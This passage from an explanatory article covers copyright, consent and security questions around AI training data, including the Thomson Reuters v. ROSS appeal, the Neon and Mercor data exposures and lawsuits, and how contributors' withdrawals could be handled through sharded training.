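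On 29 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision. The court found a "creative spark" in the editors' choices about which legal issue to cover, which facts to include and how to describe them. It also rejected ROSS's defence of fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. The court called the use of the headnotes for training "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026) because ROSS used them to build a competing product with much the same purpose.

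Critics say that headnotes leave too little room for creativity. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect an expression if there are only a few ways to express the idea. The *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025) used this doctrine to argue that individual headnotes are not copyrightable, and Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) maintains that the appeals court was wrong. The critics' argument is most persuasive for a headnote that states one simple rule, since Westlaw tells its editors to be accurate and generally to follow the court's language, and weaker for one that condenses several pages.

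ROSS has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

For now, the ruling gives requesters good reason to ask where their contractors' questions come from. It does not establish that requesters are always responsible for what contractors copy, because ROSS did not dispute that point on appeal. It also does not make a one-word label copyrightable, since a headnote can run to 800 characters and has to make sense on its own. The ruling may not apply to chatbots, because ROSS's system only retrieved passages from existing opinions. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case.

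In a pre-publication report released in May 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that training generative AI on copyrighted works is fair use in some cases and not in others. It said that knowingly using pirated or illegally accessed works should count against a developer but not decide the question on its own. On that view, a requester who keeps collecting data after noticing that contributors are uploading stolen documents would have a weaker defence. Courts do not have to follow the report.

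### Consent to new uses, and people who never consented

A contributor may agree to one use of their data and object to another. Someone who donates a recording to improve speech recognition might not want it used to clone voices, but the Common Voice licence allows both. If a company relies on consent under EU data-protection law, the consent must be specific and informed, so agreeing to "AI research" may not cover voice cloning. Companies can sometimes rely on other legal grounds, such as needing the data to carry out a contract.

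Voices and faces need particular care because people cannot change them after a leak the way they can change a password. Under EU law, a recording or photograph becomes biometric data only when software processes it in a way that can identify the person. Illinois law similarly requires companies to get written permission to collect a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face, but excludes ordinary photographs. However, anyone who downloads a photograph can create a scan from it later. Common Voice asks users to promise not to identify its speakers, which is sensible but hard to enforce.

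Many items also include people who never agreed to be in them. A person filming chores for a robot company may record a flatmate, a child or a letter on the kitchen table. The requester can ask everyone in the household for separate consent, or blur faces and documents before anyone else sees the video. Both steps can fail, and blurring makes the video more expensive to process.

Phone calls are an even clearer case. About a dozen US states, including California, generally require everyone on a private call to consent to recording. Neon's stated policy is to record only its own user on calls to people without the app. This may avoid some legal trouble, but the recording can still capture the other person's information, because people often repeat what they have just been told. TechCrunch's review of some transcripts in September 2025 suggested that a few users were also making long calls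 to secretly record conversations around them, which they had a financial reason to do because Neon paid by the minute.

### The security failures at Neon and Mercor

That month, TechCrunch reporters created a Neon account and found that any logged-in user could get other users' phone numbers, call recordings and transcripts. Neon's founder took the app offline after they reported the flaw, but Neon told users it was adding "extra layers of security" without mentioning the flaw. The reporters could not tell from their test whether anyone else had downloaded the data.

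Mercor, the expert network, suffered a confirmed breach in 2026. Hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI services, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, had acted quickly to contain the incident and had outside investigators examining it. The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data.

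Contractors began suing on 1 April. HR Dive counted at least four proposed class actions in northern California that month, all by people who had trained AI models through the platform. By late April there were at least seven, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. A proposed class action is brought on behalf of everyone in a similar position, and filing one does not prove its claims:

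| Claim | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Mercor confirmed it |
| Hackers took up to four terabytes, including source code and database records | Lapsus$ claimed it and published samples |
| The breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots | Contractors allege it |
| The breach affected more than 40,000 people | One lawsuit alleges it |
| Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients | Contractors allege it |
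| Mercor used recorded job interviews to train AI models | Contractors allege it |
| Mercor trained clients' models on material that others may own | Contractors allege it |

The figure of 40,000 comes from a complaint described in ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. ClaimDepot's *Mercor Data Breach* (2026) says Mercor had not disclosed a number by late April.

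The last three allegations concern what Mercor itself did with people's data, so they would matter even if the company had never been hacked. Applicants who record an interview to get a job may not expect it to become training data, and those who need the work cannot easily refuse. Whether Mercor broke the law will depend partly on what applicants agreed to. The legal claims include negligence, breach of implied contract and unjust enrichment, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*.

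After the breach, Meta paused its projects with Mercor and had not resumed them by July, as 茄子 reports. Contractors on those projects could lose income as well as privacy because of a flaw in software they had probably never heard of. A breach would expose less data if expert networks deleted interview recordings soon after making a hiring decision.

### Withdrawing after a model has been trained

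EU law lets people withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful. A requester can delete a recording from its own files fairly easily, but it may already have sold copies, which buyers may have altered. Huxiu reports that an AI company that buys 100,000 items may rework them into 300,000, so deleting one person's contribution would mean tracing every version derived from it.

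Removing a recording from a trained model is harder still, because the model does not store each recording in a separate place. EU data-protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that whether it is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. They did not say that every withdrawal requires a new model.

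US regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The regulator said the company had misled people about the feature and had kept the photographs of customers who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photographs and the models it had built with them. That remedy addressed the company's deception, so it does not give contributors a general right to have a model deleted if they change their minds.

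Developers can prepare for withdrawals by training in parts. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method in *Machine Unlearning* (2021) that divides the data into separate groups, trains a model on each and combines their predictions. With 20 equal groups, removing one item means retraining only one model, or about 5 per cent of the work. If several items are spread at random, the average share of models to retrain is

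share = 1 − (1 − 1/20)ᵏ

where k is the number of items. If a developer scattered an average Aya contributor's 68 text pairs at random, removing them would affect about 97 per cent of the models. Keeping each person's data in one group reduces that to 5 per cent. But even then, 50 people withdrawing together would affect about 92 per cent, and models trained on small groups of data can be less accurate. The method is a poor fit for a large chatbot, which developers usually train as a single model.

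Most requesters therefore cannot honestly promise to remove a person's influence from every model, but they can promise to delete the recording, leave it out of future training and tell buyers to do the same. They can also wait a few weeks before training on the data or selling it, and tell contributors the date after which a withdrawal will no longer affect the first model.
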